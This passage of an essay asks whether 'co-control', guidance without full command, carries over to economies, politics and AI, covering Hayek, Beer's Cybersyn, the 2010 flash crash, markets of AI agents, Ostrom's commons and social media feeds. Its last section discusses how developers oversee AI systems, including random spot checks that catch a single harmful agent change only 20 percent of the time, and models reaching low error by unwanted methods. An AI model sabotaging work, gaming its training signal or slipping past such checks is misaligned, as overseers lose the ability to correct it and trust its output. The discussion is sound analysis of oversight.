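He applies the same reasoning to AI systems that have moral status and share the world with humans. Denying them any influence just because they are not human would be prejudice, and a rule that excluded them for having different values would also exclude many people. Unlike Schmidt and Loidolt, he is inclined not to make consciousness a condition of respect. He notes that aliens with a different idea of consciousness might decide that humans lack the right kind. He admits that he has no precise test to replace it, and he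 does not work out how much influence such systems should have.

The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, which means fearing it merely for being different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that some differences do warrant fear, such as a neighbour's liking for murder. He thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that AI systems trained for human jobs will have humanlike values, but he shares Hanson's unease about trying to control what future beings will value. One reader defended Hanson by arguing that AI systems may never form a single bloc, just as clever people do not band together against everyone else. Another replied that the result might be much the same unless many of the systems reliably side with humans.

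Nathan Young, commenting on the last essay, *Loving a world you don't trust*, asked for clearer distinctions between Carlsmith's concepts. Wei Dai doubted that intuitions about tolerance formed by living with other humans would carry over to AGI, because it could greatly increase economies of scale. This is a serious objection, since tolerance among humans has worked partly because even powerful people need others, and a group of machines that could copy itself might not. Carlsmith accepts that a liberal society sometimes needs force to defend itself, so his tolerance of the paperclip lovers depends on somebody being able to stop them from intruding on others.

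## Does co-control carry over to economies?

Kelly remarks in *Out of Control* that "although we manage the national economy, it does what it wants", but he never developed the example. The book's chapter on "network economics" is about companies, which he expected to contract out even core tasks such as accounting. In his 2026 retrospective, Kelly writes that he began another chapter on the economy as a distributed system, something like a video game and something like an organism, but left it out because the book was already too big.

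Kelly's point is that millions of people respond to a tax or an interest rate in ways that no official chooses, though an economy has no wants of its own. Two men who had thought much harder about this met in 1960 and later gave opposite advice.

### Hayek and Beer in Illinois

That year the University of Illinois held a symposium on the principles of self-organisation. Stafford Beer, a socialist who ran the cybernetics department of a British steel company, presented a design for a factory without workers. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist and defender of free markets, had withdrawn his own talk because of illness but came from Chicago to listen. According to *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024), Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek thought his approach "a revelation compared with the classical modes of analysis", though Beer's word is the only evidence for this.

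Beer hoped to use a colony of living things as a factory's brain, making its business decisions. The factory's economic data would reach the colony as changes in its surroundings, and the colony's response would adjust the factory. He tried this with *Daphnia*, pond crustaceans a few millimetres long. He fed them dead leaves laced with iron filings, put the tank in an electromagnetic field, and planned to measure how the colony reorganised itself. But the animals excreted the iron, the water filled with tiny magnets, and whatever organisation had begun to form collapsed. Hancock points out elsewhere that Beer never put a national economy under such a colony.

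The experiment was weaker than the reasoning behind it. Beer thought that nobody could write down the rules connecting a changing market to the right decision, so the controller had to be a system that adapts by itself. Hayek shared this premise. In 1964 he compared social order to iron filings around a magnet, whose pattern people can predict in general but not in detail. Hancock finds it plausible that Beer's talk suggested the image. But Lewis (2016) argues in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice* that cybernetics did not shape Hayek's economics much, because Hayek had worked out his main account of markets without it.

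### Hayek's gardener

Hayek based that account on prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and a cannery on another continent uses less of it. The cannery's manager does not need to know why the price rose. Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) introduces the 1945 essay in which Hayek used tin as his example.

Some socialist economists accepted that planners needed prices and proposed imitating the market. Oskar Lange suggested in the 1930s that a planning board could announce prices and correct them by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. This is a feedback loop, and it needs far less information than a complete plan. Hayek answered that the board would still lack the knowledge that competing firms act on, such as which ship is about to sail half empty.

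Hayek (1974) did not expect computers to remove the difficulty. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, he said that they could easily do the sums once somebody had all the facts, but that finding the facts was the real problem. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can tell what kinds of moves to expect, but to predict the result they would also need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment. Economists can likewise describe the conditions under which supply will meet demand, but cannot predict the prices at which it will. Hayek concluded that policymakers should "cultivate a growth by providing the appropriate environment", as a gardener does, rather than shape results as a craftsman does.

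This is very close to Kelly's guidance, but the comparison leaves out that gardeners decide what to grow and pull up the rest. Hayek's argument is also hard to check. He blamed lasting unemployment on distorted prices and wages, usually caused by monopolies or governments, and admitted that nobody could measure the distortion or test the theory statistically. But without that measurement, nobody can tell whether a government's correction moved prices closer to the right ones or further away.

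Hayek later described the market in terms of negative feedback, in which a deviation causes a response that reduces it. A baker who charges too much loses customers and lowers the price. Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, sets out Hayek's conditions for this feedback to work. Prices must be free to move, today's prices must give some indication of tomorrow's, and only a few facts may change at a time. Some people will also suffer losses they don't deserve, because losses lead producers to do less of something. Norbert Wiener saw "no homeostasis whatever" in markets, only booms and failures.

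Each could be right about some markets, as a textbook model shows. Farmers decide how much to plant by looking at last year's price, and this year's price then settles at the level where buyers take the whole crop. If *x* is the gap between the actual price and the one that would balance the market, then

$$x_t = -\frac{d}{b}\,x_{t-1}$$

where *d* is how strongly farmers respond to price and *b* how strongly buyers do. If farmers respond half as strongly as buyers, a price that is 10 too high leads to one that is 5 too low and then one that is 2.5 too high, so the market settles down. If they respond one and a half times as strongly, the gap grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5. Farmers are correcting an error every year, but they correct it late and by too much. Prices can carry all the information Hayek described and still not steady a market.

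### Beer's design for local autonomy

Beer agreed that the centre of an organisation could not know everything, but he thought people could design its feedback so that the parts ran themselves. His viable system model, based on the human nervous system, has five functions. In a national industry, the factories do the work, and coordination between them, such as agreeing delivery dates, keeps them from getting in one another's way. Managers share out money and materials and look after the whole from day to day, planners watch the outside world, and a governing body settles policy, especially when present and future needs conflict. Each factory is also a viable system with the same five functions.

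A factory's autonomy depends on who hears about its problems, and when. Suppose a textile mill's output suddenly drops. Under Beer's design, the mill hears first and has a set time to fix the problem. The level above hears only if the mill fails to do so, so the centre rarely steps in, much as the controller rarely does in organic computing. In Hayek's account, the mill would learn about the problem from prices and profits, and nobody above it would need to hear.

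### What Cybersyn did in Chile

In July 1971 Beer unexpectedly got a chance to try this on a whole country. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in Salvador Allende's newly elected socialist government, asked Beer to help manage the industries it was nationalising. By the end of that year the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how Beer's team had time on only one mainframe computer. The team found 400 telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances, that an earlier government had bought but never installed, and used them to connect factories to the computer.

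In his notes *Project Cybersyn* (Bactra, 2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi draws on Medina's book to assess what became of each of the project's four parts.

| Part | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | A telex network between the factories and the centre | It worked, and the government used it in a crisis |
| Cyberstride | A program to spot unusual changes in each factory's figures | It ran, but too slowly to give early warning |
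| CHECO | A simulation of the economy for testing policies | It produced some models, but there is no record of any decision-maker consulting them |
| Operations room | A place for officials to see the results and decide | The team built a prototype, with slides that designers drew by hand |

In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct fuel, raw materials and its remaining trucks to where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive. Bactra agrees that it gave the government more time and a better bargaining position, but notes that telegrams would have worked as well, and that this coordination used neither Cyberstride nor any cybernetic principle. The strike ended with a political compromise that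 brought generals into Allende's cabinet.

Flores came to think that no such system could deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices or the threat of a coup. Beer instead wanted to extend the system to distribution and consumption, and to have workers build the models of their own factories. The military coup of 11 September 1973, in which Allende died, ended the project.

Cybersyn cannot settle the dispute between Beer and Hayek, because it never properly tested the part that mattered most to Beer's case, which was giving a factory time to deal with a problem on its own. When Cyberstride found a problem, staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director all at once. Cybersyn also did not set prices or decide who got what. After a warning, managers and officials still had to find another supplier themselves, so the system could not have replaced the market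 Hayek was defending. It also operated for less than two years, in an economy that the United States was trying to sabotage. We can therefore infer little about the design from its failure, or about how it would work in ordinary times from its success during a truckers' strike.

Today the software would run on a phone, but managers would still have reasons to fudge the figures they enter, whether to hide a problem or get an easier target.

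Hayek's ideas got no cleaner test in Chile, because the dictatorship that followed Allende freed markets by force. Hayek visited in 1977 and later told a Chilean newspaper that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government lacking liberalism, so he objected mainly to command over the economy.

### A market that fell too fast

In Chile the figures arrived too late to be very useful. Share trading has the opposite problem, because programs react faster than anyone can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded, according to the official summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the full findings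 that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

They traced the crash to an investment fund that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program offered contracts each minute equal to 9 percent of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule normally makes sense, since a busy market can absorb more sales. But high-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly passed them among themselves, which raised the volume even though few people wanted to keep what they bought. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts around until the count reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though no new investors have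 arrived.

This is positive feedback, in which a deviation makes itself larger. Lewis reports that the economist Ulrich Witt complained that Hayek borrowed negative feedback from cybernetics and ignored positive feedback. A defender of Hayek could reply that the fund's program ignored prices, the signal he relied on. That is fair, but traders were free to use such a program, and a free market does not guarantee that people will pay attention to prices.

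At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's program went on selling for about another five minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange disputed the official account. In a response reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the sale legitimate and said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's trading. But even a relatively small sale could set off a crash if the market was already near a tipping point.

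A circuit breaker, or pause in trading, is a constraint because it does not set a price or require anyone to buy. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) includes the regulators' conclusion that a pause gives people time to rethink and algorithms time to reset. The regulators had already introduced a trial scheme that stopped trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

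The five-second pause had covered only the futures contract. Meanwhile, buyers for many individual shares disappeared, and some trades went through at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only because the rules require them to quote something. A constraint can also cause what it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. Investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell before the market reached the limit. The markets closed early twice in four days, and the regulator dropped the rule.

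### Markets of AI agents

The fund's program followed one simple rule. Newer AI agents bargain in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to build whole markets of them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with a language model acting for each. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that served a certain dish and had live music, ask a few of them for details, and then pay one. The customer's gain from a purchase was

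$$U = V F - P$$

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer to have the request met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. *V* was twice the average price. A meal at an average price of $20 therefore brings a gain of $20 if it fits and a loss of $20 if it doesn't.

When the agents received the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one.

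A business in such a market would learn to answer quickly instead of well, even if prices were set freely. A co-control remedy would be for the marketplace to hold proposals back until several had arrived, then let the agents choose. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their market design partly caused the harm from longer lists. Today's models are much stronger than the ones they tested, so the exact figures are out of date.

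Rules that work for people may also work differently for machines. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where sellers know more than their customers, as mechanics do about cars. It compares AI agents with the people in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. When human customers could check which service they had received, the share who bought rose from 73 to 88 percent, and sellers' average profit fell only from 2.36 to 1.96 points per round. Among AI agents with no stated objective, the same change cut sellers' profit from 2.04 to 0.69. A regulator relying on the human results would misjudge who gains from the rule.

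A market can also have several stable outcomes, or equilibria, like the hollows in the marble's landscape. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies auctions in which language models compete to answer users' questions and the winner pays its own bid. Bidders therefore bid less than their answer is worth, to leave themselves a profit. Suppose one model's answer is worth 10 and another's is worth 8. If each bids half, the better answer wins by 5 to 4. If the better model bids 4 and the other bids 7, the worse answer wins and users get 8 instead of 10. Low bids can therefore harm users only if bidders reduce them by different proportions. The paper warns that some equilibria may be much worse than others. For each auction rule, it reports results for the type of question that rule handles worst, because a good average can hide poor results for some types.

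### Order that nobody wants

The American economist Paul Krugman thought that many writers on complexity treated self-organisation as an almost mystical goal. In a 1996 book quoted in Bactra Review's *The Self-Organizing Economy*, he warned that self-organisation is "not necessarily, or even presumptively, a good thing". An economy that swings regularly between boom and slump shows more order over time than one that grows smoothly, but most people would prefer smooth growth.

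His other example is a mixed city that separates into large segregated districts. The economist Thomas Schelling had shown how this can happen even if nobody wants it. Families might be content to be in a minority but move if fewer than a third of their neighbours are like them. A family with three similar neighbours out of eight would stay. If one of the three leaves and a different sort of family moves in, the share drops to a quarter, so the family moves too. Its similar neighbours then each have one fewer neighbour like them, and the moves can spread until the whole district is segregated. By most measures the city is then more organised than before.

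Krugman's warning is a stronger objection to Kelly's enthusiasm than to Hayek's view, because Hayek, unlike Kelly, gave a reason why market order should serve people. But that reason applies only when prices carry useful information, so it doesn't justify assuming that whatever pattern people's choices produce is good.

### Which tools carry over

Most ways of steering a swarm have an economic counterpart. A parliament changes the rules for everyone when it bans price-fixing. A central bank adjusts a parameter, the interest rate, and waits for the effect to spread. An online marketplace changes the environment when it decides which offers buyers see first. Governments can also act through selected members of a market, as when a central bank buys its own currency alongside other traders. Trading circuit breakers are like a controller that intervenes only when something goes out of bounds.

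Economies lack a fixed model of their members because people change their behaviour when they learn how they are being guided. Halloy and colleagues could measure how soon a cockroach leaves a shelter because the insects did not work out the robots' purpose and change their habits. The Chinese investors sold because they knew the rule, and a factory manager who knows which figures trigger a warning can adjust them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general objection that patterns measured under one policy may not hold under another.

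No one can run a national economy thirty times with the robots and thirty times without them. Markets of AI agents remove some of these limits, because researchers can rerun them and even rewrite the agents. But this is possible only while one organisation controls all the agents. Once buyers and sellers bring their own, whoever runs the market can again only shape the conditions in which the agents trade, like Hayek's gardener tending plants.

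An economy has no counterpart to the shepherd, who stands outside the flock and knows where the pen is. The officials who set interest rates live in the economy they are steering, as does everyone with an opinion about where it should go. A higher rate helps people with savings and hurts people with debts, and officials can't settle whose interests should come first through skill in guiding a market.

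## Does co-control carry over to societies and politics?

Politics involves deciding whose interests come first, which was not part of any of the herding experiments. A society differs from a flock or a robot swarm in at least three ways that affect guidance. Whoever guides it also belongs to it. Its members have their own aims, and rights that a guide has to respect. Some members have far more power to guide than others. These differences might make co-control the wrong idea for politics, or co-control might still apply, with added conditions that a shepherd can ignore.

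### Why a society is not a hive

Kelly's model of order without a commander is the beehive. In *Dodgy Analogy*, Barker quotes Kelly's remark that the marvel of the hive mind is that "no one is in control", and contrasts it with a 1989 sentence by the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, "The hive or herd are not societies". But Castoriadis also opposed central command. He spent years in Paris arguing that workers should run their own factories, partly because managers knew too little about the work they directed. Hayek and Beer distrusted central planning for much the same reason.

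Unlike bees in a hive, people can ask whether their society is a good one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cornelius Castoriadis (1922—1997)*, Castoriadis thought that every society creates its own rules, but that most believe their rules come from gods, ancestors or nature. He called a society autonomous if its members know that they made the rules and can change them. They then have to deliberate about ends as well as means, and they cannot get the answer from biology. Someone who calls the market the natural form of human life excludes the market's rules from that deliberation.

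Castoriadis accepted that much of social life organises itself. In an essay reprinted by Chto Delat, he writes that language, family life and customs are mostly beyond the reach of legislation, and that everybody is potentially a co-author of them. But he thought nobody could learn from this what they ought to do.

Barker also reports that the legal theorist Gunther Teubner replied to him at a London conference in 1997, calling it unrealistic to think that democratic deliberation could move world society in a desired direction, because its dynamics are unpredictable. Unpredictability is a good reason to take small steps and keep the power to reverse them, but it doesn't justify giving up on choosing a direction, since people who decline to choose will live with the results of other people's choices.

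### Who has the power to guide?

The critical theorists Best and Kellner, in *Kevin Kelly's Complexity Theory* (1999), do not think Kelly showed that co-control applies to an economy or a state. He introduced the idea to describe how people relate to technology. Best and Kellner do find complexity theory useful for understanding nature, and they agree that in some fields people can guide things only by giving up absolute control over them. They even call capitalism "something of a self-organizing system".

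Best and Kellner's main objection is that Kelly reasons in a circle. He uses the invisible hand, Adam Smith's metaphor for the market, to describe the evolution of life. He then treats evolution as a model for the economy and concludes that the economy steers itself. Kelly himself created the resemblance that makes the market look like a natural process governments would be foolish to disturb. Best and Kellner compare him to the Social Darwinists, who read ruthless competition into nature and then cited nature to justify it.

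This makes it easy to overlook that people made the decisions. Negotiators wrote the North American free trade agreement, and directors approved the mergers of the 1990s. Kelly writes that nobody is in control, but Best and Kellner answer that particular companies, groups and individuals have a great deal of power. They also object to the word "self-organising", because "self" treats groups with opposed interests as a single being and "organising" leaves out the firms and communities that economic change destroys. In his next book, *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998), Kelly calls workers a "dumb swarm". He argues that firms should let them operate independently, because some intelligence can come only from below, but that they still need managers to lead them. Best and Kellner object that this rules out workers' control of the firm.

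Gershenson's working notion of self-organisation supports this criticism, because it excludes systems in which one or a few elements direct the rest. One of Kelly's own rules also supports it. He observes that success breeds success in a network, since each new member makes it more attractive to the next. A network without a centre can therefore develop one without anyone planning it. For example, if two messaging services start out almost equal and newcomers join the one that more of their friends use, one service may soon have nearly everybody.

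Still, a group can have power without being in control. The banks that failed in 2008 had enormous influence over the economy but did not get what they wanted. The claim that "no one is in control" can therefore be true of outcomes but misleading about influence. Best and Kellner tend to argue as if showing that some groups have great influence refuted the claim about outcomes. They propose a critical complexity theory in which bottom-up power means direct democracy, but they don't explain how voters would direct systems too complicated for anyone to follow, the problem Kelly started from.

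Opponents of the free market can also mistake politics for nature. Dale (2018), in *‘Our world was made by nature’*, finds this mistake in the work of Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who described how markets destroyed older ways of life. Polanyi regarded society's efforts to protect itself as a spontaneous reaction, but laws that limited factory hours, for example, had campaigners and opponents, and the campaigners could have lost.

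### Communes without rules

Some of the people around Kelly had already seen groups try to do without formal politics. *From counterculture to cyberculture* (Turner, 2006) follows a circle of Californian writers and entrepreneurs around Stewart Brand. In 1968 Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for young people who were leaving the cities to found communes. Many of them had given up on parties and governments. They read Norbert Wiener on cybernetics and hoped that small-scale tools and a shared state of mind would change society instead. In 1985 Brand's circle gathered again on the WELL, an early online forum, and in 1993 its members, including Kelly, helped create *Wired*.

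As many as a million Americans joined communes between 1966 and 1973, Turner says in the interview *From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene* (Turner and Jandrić, 2015). Most communes collapsed within a year. In the ones Turner studied, men ran the meetings while women baked bread and looked after the children. He had expected these communes to be egalitarian, but without formal rules to settle who did what, people fell back on the habits they had grown up with. He sees something similar in Silicon Valley, where founders believe they are choosing on merit but recruit through their friends and end up with colleagues of the same race and background.

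The history of a circle cannot show that its ideas are wrong, and Turner did not compare these communes with similar ones that had written rules. But the communes clearly show that some people can have more say than others in a group with no commander. Having no rules also made the inequality harder to challenge, because there was no rule to amend. Turner similarly criticises describing the internet as a living thing. The description helps people grasp how fast the internet grows, but it also makes the internet seem like a force of nature, when companies, states and citizens are fighting over it.

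### When one person's freedom is another's orders

Researchers in public administration have noticed that the same arrangement can feel like self-organisation to one party and steering to another. Suppose a health ministry stops telling hospitals how to run their wards and sets only a maximum waiting time. To the ministry, the hospitals seem to be organising themselves, but a nurse whose manager tells her to move a patient before the limit is reached feels more closely directed than ever. Officials can also create disorder when they simplify a system. A simpler bus timetable may be a great improvement for the planner but ruin the arrangements of a family that depended on the old connections.

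Gershenson and Heylighen argued that an observer must choose which state of a system counts as organised. In politics, the observers are part of the system and gain or lose from that choice.

The eighteenth-century banker Richard Cantillon described an economic version of this. He imagined a landowner who first tells overseers what to grow on his estate, then lets them farm it as independent tenants and sell what they produce. Although the tenants can now choose their crops, they go on growing much the same things, because the landowner has most of the money and they need his business. Dale cites the economist Michael Perelman's view that Cantillon was the first to see clearly that competition can have essentially the same result as direct command over labour.

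### Villages that govern themselves

The best evidence for the other side comes from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals shared by many people. Economists had often assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took it over. On a shared pasture, for example, a herdsman gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the loss of grass.

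In 1483 the residents of Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, signed an agreement on how to manage their common land. A rule from 1517 allowed each household to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. The rule limited the total without anyone having to calculate how many cows the pasture could support, and neighbours could check it by counting cows. A local official fined people who sent too many, and kept half of the fine. According to SuperSummary, a study guide to Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), the long-lasting systems she examined had survived for at least 100 years, and some for as many as 1,000.

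Their rules varied too much for her to recommend any one set. What they shared were eight design principles, the first five of which appear with definitions in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*:

1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's shares match what they contribute.
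3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence.
6. Users have ways to resolve conflicts.
7. The government recognises their right to organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, smaller groups work within larger ones.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom adds that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do. She also describes experiments in which people who shared a resource took less of it and earned more in total when they were allowed to talk, although game theory predicted that talk without enforcement would make no difference.

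So it can help that the guides belong to the group. A villager who votes for too many cows will see his own go hungry, whereas a distant official will not. The members' aims can help too, because people, unlike sheep, can explain what they want and make promises. But this also makes Törbel a bad example of a hive. The villagers wrote down their rules, enforced them and could change them, which Kelly's "very dumb members" could not have done. Törbel is much closer to what Castoriadis meant by autonomy.

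The rules did not treat everyone equally, though. The 1483 agreement denied grazing rights to outsiders even if they bought land in the village, and the winter rule gave more of the common pasture to families with more hay. Field studies have also found that some users of shared resources govern themselves, working out rules and enforcing them at their own expense, while others do not.

### Plans that ignored local knowledge

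If users know things that officials do not, plans that ignore this knowledge should tend to fail. The political scientist James C. Scott collected such failures in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In one of his examples, German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-age spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Later generations did worse, and in some places output fell by 20 to 30 percent. The foresters had cleared the undergrowth, dead wood and insects because none of these appeared in their accounts.

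Tanzania's government made a similar mistake with people. Between 1973 and 1976 it moved at least five million of them into planned villages, often beside roads, so that it could provide schools and clinics and modernise farming. Many farmers ended up far from the fields whose soil and rainfall they understood. Harvests fell and the country had to import large amounts of food, although drought also contributed.

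Scott chose his cases because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often central plans fail. Some succeed, such as Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967. It worked because everyone needed to follow the same simple rule, and local experiments could not have achieved it. Scott didn't regard his cases as an argument for free markets, because he thought large companies simplify the world as ruthlessly as states do. He found that the worst disasters happened where a government was willing to use force and its people were too weak to resist. His account therefore implies that the right to object also helps prevent such disasters.

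### What makes it legitimate to guide people?

The Swedish switch was a practical success, but 83 percent of voters had rejected the idea in a 1955 referendum, and parliament decided on it anyway in 1963. Results alone evidently do not settle whether people had a right to steer others. That also depends on whether the guidance is open, whether people consent to it, and whether they can contest it or replace the guide.

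Openness comes first in practice, because people cannot object to steering they do not know about. The cockroaches in the shelter experiment could not find out that four of their companions were robots. Openness can also backfire, since people who understand a rule may find a way round it. But a guide can often publish the rule and withhold only the details that would help people evade it. A tax office can announce that it checks returns and describe broadly how it chooses them, without telling people whether their own will be checked.

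*Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper on groups made up of people and AI, requires consent to be informed, meaningful and revocable. People must understand what they are agreeing to, have a real part in the arrangement and get something in return, and be able to withdraw. British pensions show how hard it is to judge this. Since 2012 employers have had to enrol most of their workers in a pension scheme. Anyone may opt out, but only about one in ten does. The policy is public and workers can reverse their enrolment, but many of those who stay have probably never thought about it, so their consent is weak.

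For a whole society, the right to withdraw means little, because few people can leave their country over a law they dislike. Under Castoriadis's more realistic condition, a law is mine if I had an effective possibility of taking part in making it and carrying it out, even if I don't approve of the result. By that standard, a Swede who voted against the switch could still regard it as her own law if she had a fair chance to persuade parliament or replace its members, but a Tanzanian farmer whom soldiers moved could not regard the resettlement policy that way.

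That is why the power to contest matters most in politics. Consent given at the start does not last. *Self-governing systems* cites the sociologist Robert Michels, who argued that any organisation, however democratic its origins, tends to fall under the control of a few people who run it for themselves. Unequal power is therefore the hardest of the three differences for defenders of co-control to address, and it tends to grow if nobody can remove the guides. People can have the power to contest without voting on every decision. Many countries keep interest-rate decisions away from elected politicians, for example, but their parliaments can still change the central bank's instructions.

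### Who steers a social media feed?

A recommendation algorithm selects which posts a user sees first. Her clicks and the posts it shows her influence each other, so she and the algorithm fit the definition of co-control. But the company chooses what the algorithm optimises for, usually users' time or attention. The guide may also be a member with his own aims, as with Elon Musk, who owns X and is its most followed user.

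Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalties did not change. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable movement back, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Withdrawing consent to the algorithm therefore does not necessarily undo its effects.

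X lets users choose a feed in order of time. Facebook and Instagram offered a similar choice, but went back to the profiled feed when users reopened the apps. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed that does not rely on profiling them, and to remember their choice. European law also requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations, but openness has become harder to achieve. Although X published the code for its feed in January 2026, a trained neural network does most of the ranking, so the code does not reveal which posts the feed will favour.

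Replacing an algorithm with a better one is also different from switching it off. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested a replacement on X without the company's permission. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. Moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms down the feed warmed volunteers' feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by about as much. Each shift was roughly as large as the change in the United States over three years. Outsiders can therefore build a different guide, and users who know about it can choose it. However, the extension worked only in a desktop browser, and most people read social media on their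 phones, in an app that the company controls.

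## Does co-control hold for AI systems that may become more capable than people?

The network that ranks posts on X does one narrow job, and its users see the results. Larger neural networks now write software, run experiments and help build their own successors. People guide these systems too, but cannot always tell whether the work is good, and may soon be guiding systems that understand more than they do.

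### How far does a neural network organise itself?

The developers of a language model choose the text it learns from, the size and layout of the network, the objective, and how much computing to spend. They do not choose what its billions of connections will do. The connections start with random strengths. The network guesses the next word of a passage, a program measures the error *L*, and each strength *w* then changes slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

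$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is the rate at which the error rises as *w* rises, and *η* sets the size of the step. If the rate is 2 and *η* is 0.01, the connection weakens by 0.02. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a process had produced in a very small network. The network had learned to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours. It represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations. This method is sound, and nobody had programmed it. Nobody has yet explained a large language model this completely.

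The error signal comes from outside the network, so training is closer to guided self-organisation than to self-organisation alone. Training is also far more thorough than herding, because the error signal reaches every connection at every step, while a dog affects only the sheep near it. But the signal reflects only what the developers measure, and a network can reach a low error by a method they would not have wanted.

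### How people guide AI systems now

After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, much as the director's favourite takes strengthened Mickey's gestures. The grader may be a person, another model, or a test of whether a program runs.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave and train it on the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It allows Claude to disagree openly and to refuse a task, but asks it not to lie, sabotage work or undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. Anthropic also says it plans to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. The constitution settles who wins a disagreement, which Kelly left open. Under these rules, Mickey could refuse to walk off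 the cliff, but he could not stop the programmers from rewriting him. However, a written rule guides a model only as far as training has made the model follow it.

When a model works as an agent, people mostly set it a task, check on it occasionally, and review the result. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also confines models to closed environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds further safeguards for public use.

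The layers matter because spot checks are good at revealing a pattern of harmful actions but poor at preventing a single one. Suppose an agent makes 300 changes to a program in a day and an engineer has time to check 60 of them, chosen at random. If one change is harmful, the engineer has a 20 percent chance of finding it. If ten are harmful, the chance of finding at least one is about 90 percent.

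### How much steering remains?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). This figure counts a one-line correction the same as a day of rewriting, so it shows how often people take part but little about how much they do.

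OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did best at watching training runs for problems (79 percent) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models (25 percent). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If they have stopped assigning tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better.

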